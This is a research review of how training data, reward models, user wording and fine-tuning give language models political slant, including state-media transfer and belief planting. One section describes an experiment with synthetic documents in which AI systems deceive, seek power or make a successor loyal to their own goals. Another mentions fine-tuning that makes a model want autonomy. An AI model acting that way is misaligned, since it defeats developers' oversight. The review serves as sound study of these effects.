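Ceron and colleagues found that the OLMo 3 base model already leaned in the same direction as the finished assistant, though on two of the eight issues the lean was not statistically significant. This suggests that the direction of the slant came from pretraining rather than post-training. Post-training may have strengthened the slant, since its example answers took a significantly stronger stance than the pretraining corpora on five issues.

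Bladon and Bent (2026) reached a different conclusion about attitudes to countries in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*. They compared the base and chat versions of seven models from American, French and Chinese companies. The models read short descriptions of conflicts, such as one country shooting down another's aircraft, and chose which side had acted more justifiably. The researchers swapped the countries' roles and name order, so a model with no preference between countries would score about zero.

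The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral on China, but the chat version favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. Instructing it to answer as neutrally as possible reduced this preference without removing it. The chat model also preferred an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, Zhaodong, to one called Bretherland, so its preference did not depend only on facts about real countries. Chinese web data contain a good deal of state-scripted text, which makes the base model's neutrality hard to explain if slant comes only from the corpus.

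Post-training moved six of the seven models in the direction expected from their makers' home countries. The Western models became less favourable to China, and three of the four Chinese models became more favourable. But this result could easily happen by chance (p = 0.125), and only Qwen ended up clearly pro-China. The base models may also have had preferences that a forced choice between two letters did not reveal. The scenarios left out Taiwan, Xinjiang and other subjects on which Chinese models' preferences are likely to be strongest.

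Base models are hard to test, which also makes older findings harder to interpret. *MillStone* (2025), a study of how models respond to arguments, summarises Rozado's 2024 work as showing that base models are relatively unbiased and fine-tuned models lean left. However, inconsistent answers can also produce a score near the centre, so the lean may become clearer after post-training partly because the model has learned to answer the question.

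*Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on developers. In late 2024, the researchers asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, such as Edward Snowden, in up to six languages. Each model then read its own description in a new conversation and rated how positively it portrayed the person, on a five-point scale. This is closer to ordinary use than a questionnaire, but the rating combines slant in the description with slant in the model's judgement of it. The researchers also tagged each person from a set of 61 labels, such as support for the European Union or opposition to it, and averaged the ratings for each tag.

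The models' ratings differed by their developers' region. Western models gave relatively positive ratings to people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups, while Russian models did so for people associated with Russia and nationalisation. American models answering in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much higher than Chinese models answering in Chinese did. The Chinese models gave higher ratings to many Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders.

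These regional differences could come from training data, because Chinese and American companies train on different mixtures of text. Differences within a country are harder to explain that way. In English, Google's Gemini was more favourable than other American models to people associated with progressive values, and xAI's Grok was more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models in role-playing conversations and found that seven leaned left, while Grok's average was slightly, but not significantly, right of centre.

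American companies probably all draw on much the same English-language web, so these differences likely come from the companies' own decisions. Those decisions could concern which documents to keep for pretraining as well as post-training, and Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify the causes. They also found that the language of the question affected the ratings. A model's weights stay the same when a user switches languages, so a natural explanation is that the text in each language contains different associations. The corpus could therefore account for much of the difference between languages and part of the difference between regions. It explains less of the contrast between Gemini and Grok, unless their developers filtered the web very differently.

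Tijl De Bie, the senior author, told Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, that these effects "may be relatively small when considered in isolation" but could have a substantial impact given how widely people will use the models.

### Reward models trained for truth

Post-training can introduce a political lean even when developers don't intend one, for example through the reward models that score answers. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested three public reward models on 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. All three gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

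These reward models had learned from people's preferences between answers, which may include political preferences, so the researchers trained new ones to reward only truth. They used four collections of true and false statements, covering subjects such as science and everyday facts, and three sizes of Pythia model. Political content made up about 2% of one collection and less than 1% of the others, and the researchers removed what they found. Still, 11 of the 12 combinations of collection and model size favoured left-leaning statements, and the preference was usually stronger in larger models.

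The models' preference for left-leaning statements was especially strong on labour unions, but on taxation they preferred right-leaning ones. The researchers suspected that true statements might share some feature of style with left-leaning ones, so they also trained a very simple model that could only learn short word patterns. It reproduced the left lean on only one of the four collections, which suggests that style does not explain most of the result.

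Some left-leaning statements may have had more evidence behind them, for example on climate change, in which case preferring them would be a preference for accuracy. This explanation is less convincing for questions of value, such as how much power unions should have. Another possibility is that GPT-3.5, which wrote all the political statements, made the left-leaning ones sound more factual.

The truth datasets contained almost no politics, so they probably did not teach the models a political preference directly. The base models may already have associated truthfulness with left-leaning views, perhaps because left-leaning text in the Pile appears more often alongside scientific or encyclopaedic writing. Fulay and colleagues did not test this explanation, but if it is correct, training for truth brought out a slant that came from the corpus.

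Later research supports the idea that reward models inherit preferences from pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They recorded how each model scored every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, while Gemma-based models gave relatively high scores to words about love and relationships. The difference remained when the researchers trained reward models from both base models with identical data and settings, and it was already present in the pretrained models.

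Some of the apparent effect of post-training may therefore come from pretraining. But Llama and Gemma differ in design as well as training data, and valuing freedom over love is not the same as favouring a political party.

### The user's own wording

The user's question can also contain slant. A person who asks about "illegal immigrants" may get a different answer from the same model than one who asks about "undocumented migrants". In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) use the term "ideological mimicry" for a shift in a model's stance towards the position that the user's words suggest. Their experiment covered ten models and ten political topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. They preregistered it, recording their predictions before collecting the data, which makes it harder to report only the results that fit.

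The researchers varied the questions by replacing politically loaded terms with the other side's terms, building opposing assumptions into the question, or adding a short description of the user. On a five-point scale, changing the terms shifted answers by an average of 0.74 points, and changing the assumptions shifted them by 1.14. Answers to self-described liberals and conservatives differed by 0.61 to 1.48 points, depending on the model. Race, gender, age and education had little effect. This fits Törnberg and Schimmel's finding that models adjust their survey answers to the asker's politics.

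Changing only the terms reversed which side a model supported in 16.9% of matched pairs for the seven open-weight models and 4.2% for the three closed ones. Among the open-weight models, reversals were more common in multiple-choice answers (24.0%) than in free text (9.8%), though the free-text figure ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which language model judged the answers. A multiple-choice test could therefore exaggerate how often ordinary users see a model switch sides.

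Some of this adaptation is justified. "Illegal" and "undocumented" differ in meaning, so the two versions of a question are not quite equivalent. The assumptions in the questions differ even more. One might mention pressure on public services and another economic growth, and a sensible person could agree that immigration causes both. Part of the 1.14-point shift may therefore reflect the model's agreement with a reasonable claim rather than a change in its view of the policy.

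Differences in users' wording can explain why two people get different answers from one model, but they cannot easily explain the overall lean that Ceron and colleagues found, because every model received the same 239 statements in many forms. The corpus may still contribute to those different answers, since a model that learned from right-leaning articles containing "illegal immigrants" might respond to a question containing that phrase with a similar slant. Sycophancy learned in post-training could produce the same result, and the experiment did not compare models at different stages of training to find out which matters more.

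Compared with answers to ordinary survey questions, wording from the side that liberal users tend to support shifted answers 0.74 points toward that side, while wording from the other side shifted them only 0.23 points the other way. If models simply copied the user's slant, the two shifts should be about equal, so the difference may reflect a lean that the models already had from pretraining or post-training.

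## What further pretraining on slanted text does to a model

Ceron and colleagues found a correlation between training corpora and models' opinions, but this does not establish that the corpora shape the opinions. Further pretraining tests this more directly. Researchers continue a finished base model's next-token training on additional documents and compare its answers before and after. If they train several copies on different documents and keep everything else the same, a consistent difference between the copies must come from the documents.

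In an early experiment, described in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) trained copies of two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news sites and Reddit. The models' Political Compass scores generally moved left after training on left-leaning text and right after training on right-leaning text. The most striking change was in RoBERTa, whose social score fell from 2.97 (mildly authoritarian) to −3.03 (mildly libertarian) after training on left-leaning Reddit forums.

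Most of the shifts were much smaller. News articles changed RoBERTa's social score by an average of 0.64 points, and Reddit text changed it by 1.60. Debevc and colleagues later produced shifts of about 0.64 points just by changing the language of the test. RoBERTa also fills in blanks rather than writing answers, so Feng and colleagues inferred its opinion from whether words like "agree" or "disagree" were more probable in the blank. The experiment was an early sign of transfer, but it is weak evidence of what a chatbot's users would read.

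### Scripted news in the training data

Waight and colleagues published the most extensive investigation so far, a set of six linked studies, in *Nature*. They focus mainly on China because researchers can trace how its government controls the news. Central authorities, including the Communist Party's Publicity Department, send newspapers scripts to print, so the same wording appears in many of them. The researchers combined 530,694 articles that earlier work had traced to such scripts with 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political doctrine. They call the combined collection state-coordinated media.

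The first study searched for this material in CulturaX, a public training dataset made from web pages, with about 190 million Chinese documents. A program compared the five-word sequences in each document with those in the state-coordinated articles and counted a match when the cosine similarity reached 0.2. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs. Even among pairs just above the threshold, one assistant judged that 86% involved copying, either from one text to the other or from a shared source, and the other assistant judged that 95% did.

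About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. Between 3% and 24% of documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions matched, depending on the keyword, while documents about football or the weather stayed close to the overall rate.

The researchers note that 1.64% is about 41 times the share of documents from Chinese Wikipedia's website. However, the 1.64% counts documents by shared wording, while the Wikipedia figure counts them by web address and so misses copies of its text on other sites. When the researchers searched for Wikipedia's wording in the same way, state-coordinated media still matched 12 times as many documents as Wikipedia did.

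Only about 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. Most were other web pages that contained passages of official phrasing, so a developer who blocked government websites would miss most of the matches. A match does not prove that a page supports the government, because a blogger who quotes an official statement at length to criticise it would also produce one.

Companies do not publish the training data of commercial models, so the second study tested what the models had memorised. The researchers selected 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and about as many typical of other Chinese web text. They gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of each phrase. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state-media phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as the others.

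In CulturaX, 44% of the ordinary openings had only one recorded continuation, compared with about 6% of the official ones, which suggests that official slogans were not easier to guess. The models very likely saw official text in training. But a model can recite a slogan without taking on its slant, so this study shows exposure, not transfer.

### Three copies of one model

The third study is the causal core of the project, because it is the only one in which the researchers chose what a model read. They used Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta with 13 billion weights, which had seen very little Chinese. They gave separate copies further pretraining on three sets of Chinese documents:

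- scripted news
- unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
- general web text from CulturaX, matched by length only, after removing documents that resembled state-coordinated media

The researchers trained each copy on up to 64,000 examples of at most 512 tokens and saved a version after every 6,400. They then taught every version to answer questions, using the same 6,706 mostly English examples, and asked it 144 questions about China in Chinese, such as whether its local elections are fair. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a Llama model that had received no extra Chinese text, and chose the answer more favourable to China.

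After training on only 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. All three sets of documents made the answers more favourable, scripted news most of all. The table summarises how the final versions answered one of the questions, "Is China an autocracy?"

| Added training text | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, power is concentrated in the central government |
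| General web text | Yes, and the Communist Party leads the government |
| Unscripted state-controlled news | No, it is a socialist state with a hybrid system |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democratic country |

Training on three sets of documents let the researchers separate several possible causes. If they had used only scripted news, they could not have ruled out that the whole change came from teaching a mostly English model more Chinese. The results from the copy trained on general web text show that some of it did. The unscripted news covered similar subjects and came from newspapers under the same government's control, so the remaining gap between the copy trained on it and the copy trained on scripted news is good evidence that the scripts themselves had an effect.

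Neither comparison set is both neutral and on the same topics as the scripted news. Unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers are slanted too, so comparing scripted news with them probably understates how much government slant transfers overall. General web text contains less of that slant but covers different subjects, so that comparison mixes the effects of slant and topic. The two kinds of news were also matched only loosely, using categories as broad as business and finance. Reports on the same events by independent Chinese-language newspapers would make a better comparison.

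Because a win rate doesn't measure the size of each difference, the researchers also had GPT-4o rate each answer on its own. Scripted news again produced the largest increase in positive answers. They reached the same conclusions with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, and with a training method that adjusted the weights less freely, so the effect does not seem to be specific to one model.

The size of this effect in commercial models is much less certain, and several features of the experiment probably exaggerate it. Llama 2 had been trained on so little Chinese that the added articles made up a large part of its Chinese training text. The articles also came at the end of its pretraining, and Waight and colleagues acknowledge that later examples probably influence a model more than earlier ones. When they translated the question-answering examples into Chinese, the effect of scripted news became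 smaller. Commercial models get far more post-training than this, some of it presumably in Chinese. The figure of almost 80% is therefore strong evidence that state media can change a model's answers, but it does not measure how much state media has changed ChatGPT's.

### Why the language of training matters

The scripted news articles the model was trained on were in simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China. When the researchers asked the model the same questions about China in several other languages, the effect was largest in traditional Chinese, followed by Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean. English answers also became somewhat more favourable.

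This order matches how many tokens each language shares with simplified Chinese. A question in Chinese shares many tokens with the news articles, so it is more likely to bring out the continuations the model learned from them. A Japanese question shares some characters with the articles, and an English one shares almost none. Waight and colleagues also cite research showing that some of a model's weights matter mainly for particular groups of languages. Other weights serve many languages, which may be how part of the effect reached English.

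Shared topics may be part of the explanation, along with shared tokens. Japanese and Chinese texts have more topics in common than, say, Spanish and Chinese texts do, and the experiment did not vary the two factors separately.

Whatever the exact cause, the pattern suggests a way to test commercial models whose training data are secret. If Chinese state media influenced them, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English.

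### Commercial models and other countries

The fourth study tested this prediction. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages and translated the answers so that each pair was in one language. Nine research assistants, who did not know which answer came from which question, chose the more favourable answer in each pair. For questions about China, they picked the answer to the Chinese question 75.3% of the time. For control questions about other countries, they did so 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance.

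Many of the control questions behind that second figure produced a clear preference one way or the other, but these roughly cancelled out. In a repeat of the test by country, using an LLM judge, several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese than in English. Chinese media cover China's allies sympathetically, so one would expect this result if those media had shaped the answers.

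Larger models also had a bigger gap on questions about China. The judge preferred the answer to the Chinese question in 68.8% of cases for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus, and in 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o.

A gap between languages could have other causes. Chinese speakers may write more warmly about their country without government direction. Censorship also removes criticism from the web, which would make the remaining text more favourable even if no newspaper printed a script. And a model may treat the language of a question as a sign of what the user wants to hear, much as Törnberg and Schimmel found that models adapt to an asker's stated politics. The audit cannot separate these causes, which is why the training experiment matters.

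The fifth study replaced the researchers' questions with real ones that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. It took 822 from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The commercial models were again more favourable in Chinese. The researchers estimate that only about 1.7% of Chinese-language conversations in WildChat began with a prompt related to Chinese politics. In a sample of 98 of these, 46 users asked the chatbot to produce text, often for school or work, and 29 wanted information or an opinion. Slant in the answers could therefore end up in essays and reports that people present as their own.

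The sixth study went beyond China to 37 countries, including Denmark, Japan, Turkey and Turkmenistan, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. The researchers ranked the countries by Reporters Without Borders' index of press freedom. Four commercial models answered questions about each country's institutions and leaders in the national language and in English. The less press freedom a country had, the more its national-language answers tended to favour it compared with the English ones.

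The result held with other measures of media freedom, and usually when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison language. The researchers also asked about the United States and China in each of the 37 languages and generally did not find the same pattern, which makes it unlikely that some languages simply produce more positive answers about everything. But countries without a free press differ from others in many ways, and only ten of the 37 were in the two lowest categories of press freedom. The study shows a correlation that fits the Chinese findings, but it does not separately prove that state media caused the slant in each country.

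Models from different developers can also differ in slant when they answer in the same language. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, gave answers more favourable to China than those of GPT-4o, an American model, on 99% of the questions, in both languages. The comparison does not show whether training data or post-training caused the difference, because the developers may have differed in both.

The commercial models in the main studies date from 2023 and 2024, but Waight and colleagues have since replicated the results of the memorisation test, the comparison of Chinese with English and the 37-country study on the newest models available at publication. Chatbots that search the web may add to the gap, since *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) found that AI systems cite state outlets more when asked in a country's own language.

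Waight and colleagues accept that none of their studies is decisive alone. They could identify only part of the text that the Chinese government influences, and nobody outside the companies can compare a commercial model with a version not trained on state media. Their argument depends on the six results fitting together. The least certain step is the inference from the open model, where they controlled the training text, to the commercial models, where they could only observe the answers.

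The researchers expect an institution to influence models most when it publishes a lot of consistently worded text in a language that has little other text online and few speakers elsewhere. Uyghur, with its high share of state media, fits at least part of this description. In a smaller study of official vaccination schedules, the researchers found signs that public health agencies influence models in a similar way, so the same process can spread sound medical advice as well as political slant.

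### A view or an imitation

A model that calls China a democracy after reading scripted news might only be imitating the articles. To distinguish imitation from belief, Slocum and colleagues say a model believes a claim deeply if it uses the claim in related tasks, keeps to it when challenged, and represents it internally much like things it learned in ordinary training. Training on synthetic documents did well on the first two criteria, as with the false baking temperature. The researchers also tested whether closer scrutiny would expose the planted claims.

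Telling the trained models that their training had included something false and that they should answer from first principles only slightly reduced their agreement with the planted claims. Extra reasoning did not help much either. One model recalled that bakers commonly recommend 350°F and still settled on 450°F.

The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity and separates true statements from false ones. The probe usually classed planted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false. A stricter probe could still tell most planted claims from real knowledge. The exceptions were highly plausible claims, such as invented news from after the model's original training data ended. Models did not consistently treat claims that contradicted basic science as true. For example, a model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics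 problems but identified it as false when asked to find errors in a text.

These results suggest that a model could absorb slant rather than only imitate it. Slanted news rarely contradicts facts as firmly established as gravity, and much of it is true or arguable. Slocum and colleagues also found that a planted claim spreads further when the training documents are varied than when they paraphrase a single text. Official Chinese phrasing appears in many kinds of web pages, which may give it some of that variety.

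However, Waight and colleagues asked direct questions and did not argue with the answers, so their experiment cannot show whether the change would survive a challenge. There is reason to doubt that it would, because the model's answers changed most in the language of the articles, while someone who believed that China was a democracy would say so in both English and Chinese. Slocum and colleagues planted isolated facts, and they note that value judgements may behave differently. "China is a democracy" is partly a factual claim and partly a judgement about what counts as democracy.

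Sutradhar and Roger trained a model to accept whatever facts appeared in a labelled part of its prompt. This worked better than prompting an ordinary model, but the facts held up less well against objections over several turns than facts that other models had learned from 10,000 documents each. Training on documents seems to make a claim harder to dislodge than putting it in the prompt, even when the model has been trained to believe its prompt.

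Evidence also suggests that the political leaning of documents can change how a model treats people, as well as its answers about policies. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) staged about 150,000 conversations in which simulated users tried to persuade models. The models accepted arguments from left-leaning users more readily than from right-leaning ones, even when both defended the same position. For example, both might oppose a tax increase, the left-leaning user because it would burden workers and the right-leaning user because the state should do less.

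The researchers then fine-tuned models on matching versions of 52,304 articles from Wikipedia and from Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopaedia launched by Elon Musk's company xAI. Fine-tuning on different political corpora could largely erase the preference for left-leaning users, or reverse it. Because the two encyclopaedias covered the same subjects, this design controls for topic better than most. The training articles were also very unlike the debates used in the test, so copying does not easily explain a change in the debates. The result suggests adoption in the sense used earlier, although the two versions of an article could differ in quality, length and style as well as politics.

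A model that gives balanced answers may still have a slant. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) compared a base model with the assistant made from it. The researchers altered each model's internal activity in directions associated with political topics. The base model's text became partisan, while the assistant's remained balanced. One interpretation is that post-training stopped partisan associations from affecting the assistant's answers but did not remove them.

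The study also reports that the alteration shifted an internal partisan score equally in both models. This adds little support, because the score depends only on the direction of the alteration and would shift equally whatever the models had learned. The difference between the texts is better evidence, and it suggests that further pretraining could leave a slant that ordinary questions to a finished assistant do not reveal.

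### Text about AI and a model's own conduct

Training text also includes a great deal about artificial intelligence, such as novels about murderous computers and research papers about systems that deceive their developers. If text about China can change a model's answers about China, text about AI might change how a model behaves when someone tells it that it is an AI. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a controlled experiment.

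The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, which is closer to the ideal experiment than further pretraining. They trained one model on about 550 billion tokens of ordinary text. For a second, they filtered out most discussion of AI. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, including news stories, research papers and film summaries, which made up about 1% of the total. In one set of synthetic documents, AI systems facing difficult choices acted as their developers intended, which researchers call aligned behaviour. In the other, the AI systems deceived people, sought power or otherwise acted against those intentions.

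The models then answered 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one, the model designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The synthetic documents depicted situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers held back the other 1,503 to see whether any change would extend to new situations. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option before post-training.

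| Pretraining text | Questions with related documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most AI content removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The two sets of synthetic documents covered the same situations in almost equal numbers, so neither subject matter nor quantity can explain the gap between 51% and 9%. But the sets were slanted in opposite directions, so the gap alone does not show how much each contributed. A third set that described AI systems in similar detail, without showing what they chose, would provide a neutral baseline for measuring this.

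The effect of the documents about misaligned AI is much less clear. A model guessing between the two options in each question would choose the misaligned one 50% of the time, so 45% and 51% may both reflect guessing more than a preference for bad behaviour. These documents also made no difference on the held-out questions. Removing ordinary writing about AI lowered the misaligned share on both sets of questions, which is stronger evidence that such writing does harm, but the filter removed neutral and positive texts about AI along with the alarming ones.

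Part of the benefit survived post-training. When the researchers also instructed the finished assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about aligned AI chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on extra stories of misaligned AI also behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct in post-training. A slant in pretraining can therefore have the opposite effect in the finished assistant, which is a reason for caution about experiments that test only base models.

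These models were small, the questions were multiple choice, and the researchers did only one training run for each mixture of text. Their post-training also left out several methods that leading companies use. The large effect of the documents about aligned AI is unlikely to be due to chance variation between runs, but differences of a few points might be.

The timing of the documents also mattered. In models tested before post-training, documents added near the end of training changed choices more than documents spread throughout. After post-training, a model trained on documents about aligned AI only in the last 1% of its training chose the misaligned option 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model trained on roughly ten times as many such documents from the start. Documents about misaligned AI could also cause a lasting increase in misaligned choices if they were added late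 enough. These results support Waight and colleagues' warning that the scripted news in their experiment may have had more influence because Llama was trained on it last.

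## How narrow fine-tuning data shifts opinions on unrelated topics

Fine-tuning comes even later in training than the documents Tice and colleagues added at the end of pretraining, and it needs very little text. A company might fine-tune a finished assistant on a few hundred example answers about its own business, and several experiments suggest that such examples can also change the assistant's answers on subjects the examples don't cover.

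### Earlier evidence

*Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) gave an early sign, from research on gender and identity, that fine-tuning data deserves attention. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa to guess people's occupations from their online biographies and, separately, to detect toxic comments. Before fine-tuning, they tried three changes: weakening the model's existing gender associations, adding random noise to some of its weights, and skipping pretraining. None of these changed the occupation classifier's bias much. It recognised surgeons about 1.3 times as often when their biographies had used "he" as when they had used "she", however strongly the researchers corrected the pretrained model.

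The make-up of the fine-tuning data predicted these gaps much better than the pretrained model's bias did. But balancing the number of "he" and "she" biographies in each occupation barely changed the results, perhaps because the biographies still described men and women differently.

The researchers trained these classifiers on more than 100,000 examples and tested them on the same task. In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) looked at whether fine-tuning a model on one topic shifts its opinions on others. They had GPT-4 write about 6,000 questions on six political topics, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 on up to about 1,000 answers from one side on one topic, leaving out questions that touched on the other five.

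Fine-tuning on one topic also shifted the models' answers on others. For example, training GPT-3.5 on right-leaning answers about race made it lean strongly right on science. For Llama, 100 answers about gender were enough to shift its answers on the economy and race, although 100 right-leaning ones had almost no effect on its answers about immigration. Training on 1,000 such answers still had a substantial effect when the researchers mixed them with about 50 times as many general-purpose examples.

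Chen and colleagues prompted the models for a response reflecting "a distinct political ideology", which probably exaggerated these shifts by leading models with only a mild preference to express it strongly. They also gave the models the Political Compass Test, and the scores moved in the expected directions, so the effect does not depend on that one prompt.

### Economics without politics

The training answers in that experiment covered openly political subjects, so a careful developer might have spotted the risk. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat used material that a developer could easily consider harmless. Their main datasets share 200 technical questions about economics. Claude Opus 4 wrote a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer to each, all in dry academic prose, with no mention of parties or politicians. The researchers checked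 that the answers were factually defensible and on topic, and every dataset passed OpenAI's moderation check. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each dataset.

One of the questions is what determines the best tax base. The right-leaning answer emphasizes that taxes on capital and profits discourage investment and encourage avoidance, while the left-leaning answer emphasizes that capital income is concentrated among the rich, so taxing it is essential to a progressive system. An economist could defend either answer. Much of the slant comes from which considerations each answer includes, so this is close to a test of whether informational bias can spread.

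The researchers also made two variations of the economics data. In one, Claude rewrote the academic answers in the conversational style of a typical chatbot while keeping their arguments. The other has answers to 62 practical business questions, such as whether a company should issue bonds or borrow from a bank. Other datasets, with 50 to 150 examples each, cover music, food safety, workplace policy and the marketing of dietary supplements.

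### Breadth

The researchers define breadth as the range of topics on which fine-tuning changes a model's slant. A GPT-4.1 judge scored each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left). For each question *p*, the shift is the difference between the average scores after and before fine-tuning:

Δ(*p*) = s̄(*p*, fine-tuned model) − s̄(*p*, original model).

They averaged these shifts within ten categories, including criminal justice, health, education and personal relationships. A category counts towards breadth if its average shift differs significantly from zero. The table shows the average over all ten categories, with negative numbers for shifts to the right.

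| Economics data | Right-leaning | Balanced | Left-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | −0.20 | −0.05 | +0.20 |
| Conversational | −0.13 | −0.02 | +0.16 |
| Practical business | −0.13 | −0.01 | +0.15 |

Every slanted dataset produced a significant shift in the expected direction in all ten categories. The academic datasets also changed answers about everyday matters such as shopping and food, though answers about hobbies and games shifted much less (−0.02 and +0.05).

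When the balanced answers serve as a neutral control on the same topic, transfer for the academic data is 0.15 to the right and 0.25 to the left. The researchers suggest that even balanced economics has right-leaning implications compared with GPT-4.1's usual answers. Alternatively, the balanced examples may have taught the model to be more balanced. The original model's average score was about 0.58, and training on these examples moved it 0.05 to the right, closer to the midpoint.

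The pattern also appeared with judge models from Anthropic and Google and with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. It appeared again in a test without a judge, in which the models chose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning option. The original model picked the left-leaning option 70% of the time, averaged over both option orders. This rose to 86% after left-leaning training and fell to 59% after balanced training and 42% after right-leaning academic training.

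On the Political Compass, the original model's economic score was −8.38. Fine-tuning on right-leaning academic answers moved it to −4.00, but fine-tuning on balanced answers moved it slightly further, to −3.50. This fits Kamal and colleagues' finding that neutral fine-tuning data can change these scores too.

### Amplification

A model might already associate a view on taxes with a view on prisons, in which case a few examples in its prompt could bring out the same opinions. To test this, the researchers gave the original GPT-4.1 five of the training questions with their answers and told it to keep the same style, perspective and values on all topics. This technique is called few-shot prompting. Amplification is the extra shift that fine-tuning produces:

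amplification = Δ(fine-tuned model) − Δ(prompted model).

The next table gives average shifts for the academic datasets.

| Training data and test questions | Fine-tuned | Prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning, new economics questions | −0.26 | −0.21 |
| Right-leaning, other topics | −0.20 | −0.01 |
| Left-leaning, new economics questions | +0.24 | +0.17 |
| Left-leaning, other topics | +0.20 | +0.15 |

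Five examples in the prompt reproduced most of fine-tuning's effect on economics. On other topics, they reproduced about three-quarters of the leftward shift but almost none of the rightward one. On criminal justice, the model prompted with right-leaning economics moved 0.11 to the left, while the fine-tuned model moved 0.31 to the right. GPT-4.1 already leaned left, and the researchers suggest that prompting cannot easily override its safety training. Fine-tuning seems to overcome whatever limits the rightward shift under prompting.

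The comparison is uneven, however, because the prompt contained five examples, while fine-tuning used 200 examples four times each. Some of the amplification may come from the amount of text rather than the change to the model's weights. Putting all 200 examples in the prompt would be a fairer test.

Few-shot prompting could still let developers preview, with little compute, which way a dataset will push a model. The researchers tried it on a dataset that another team had used to train GPT-4.1 to say it was conscious. On 20 related attitudes, such as wanting more autonomy, the prompted model gave the relevant response 27.4% of the time on average, close to the fine-tuned model's 31.5%. But prompting with examples of insecure code did not reproduce the harmful behaviour that fine-tuning on such code can cause, so a harmless preview does not prove that a dataset is safe.

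### Extreme answers

The researchers also wrote 85 prompts that invite extreme right-wing answers, on subjects such as race science and antisemitism, and 85 that invite extreme left-wing answers, such as excuses for communist atrocities or revolutionary violence. A judge scored how firmly each answer resisted the prompt, and the extremity score is 1 minus that score.

| Model | Right-wing test | Left-wing test |
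|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4.1 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Right-leaning economics, academic | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Right-leaning economics, conversational | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Balanced economics, academic | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Balanced economics, conversational | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Left-leaning economics, academic | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Left-leaning economics, conversational | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| Preference for country music | 0.65 | 0.30 |
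| Preference for pop, indie and hip-hop | 0.28 | 0.40 |

In the second row, the academic version scored 0.31 on the left-wing test, slightly more than on the right-wing test and almost three times the original model's score. This does not fit well with the idea that training on right-leaning economics simply makes a model right-wing.

Academic writing may teach a model to discuss any claim in a detached way, including claims it would otherwise have rejected. The model trained on the same right-leaning arguments in a friendlier, conversational style had a left-wing score of only 0.14, while its right-wing score was about the same as the academic version's. Similarly, the model trained on left-leaning economics had a right-wing score of 0.17 with academic prose and 0.08 with conversational prose.

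The scoring rules may make detachment look worse than it is. A neutral or evasive answer, or a refusal without explanation, gets an extremity score of 0.4 to 0.6 even if it contains nothing extreme. Presenting both sides of a bigoted claim also counts against the model.

The balanced academic model and the right-leaning model both scored 0.28 on the right-wing test, so this result showed no separate effect of the right-leaning slant. When the researchers later repeated the test with five answers per prompt instead of three, the extremity scores were 0.40 for the right-leaning model, 0.29 for the balanced one and 0.14 for the original. The slant does seem to make extreme answers more likely, but balanced training also raised the score, by more than half as much as right-leaning training did.

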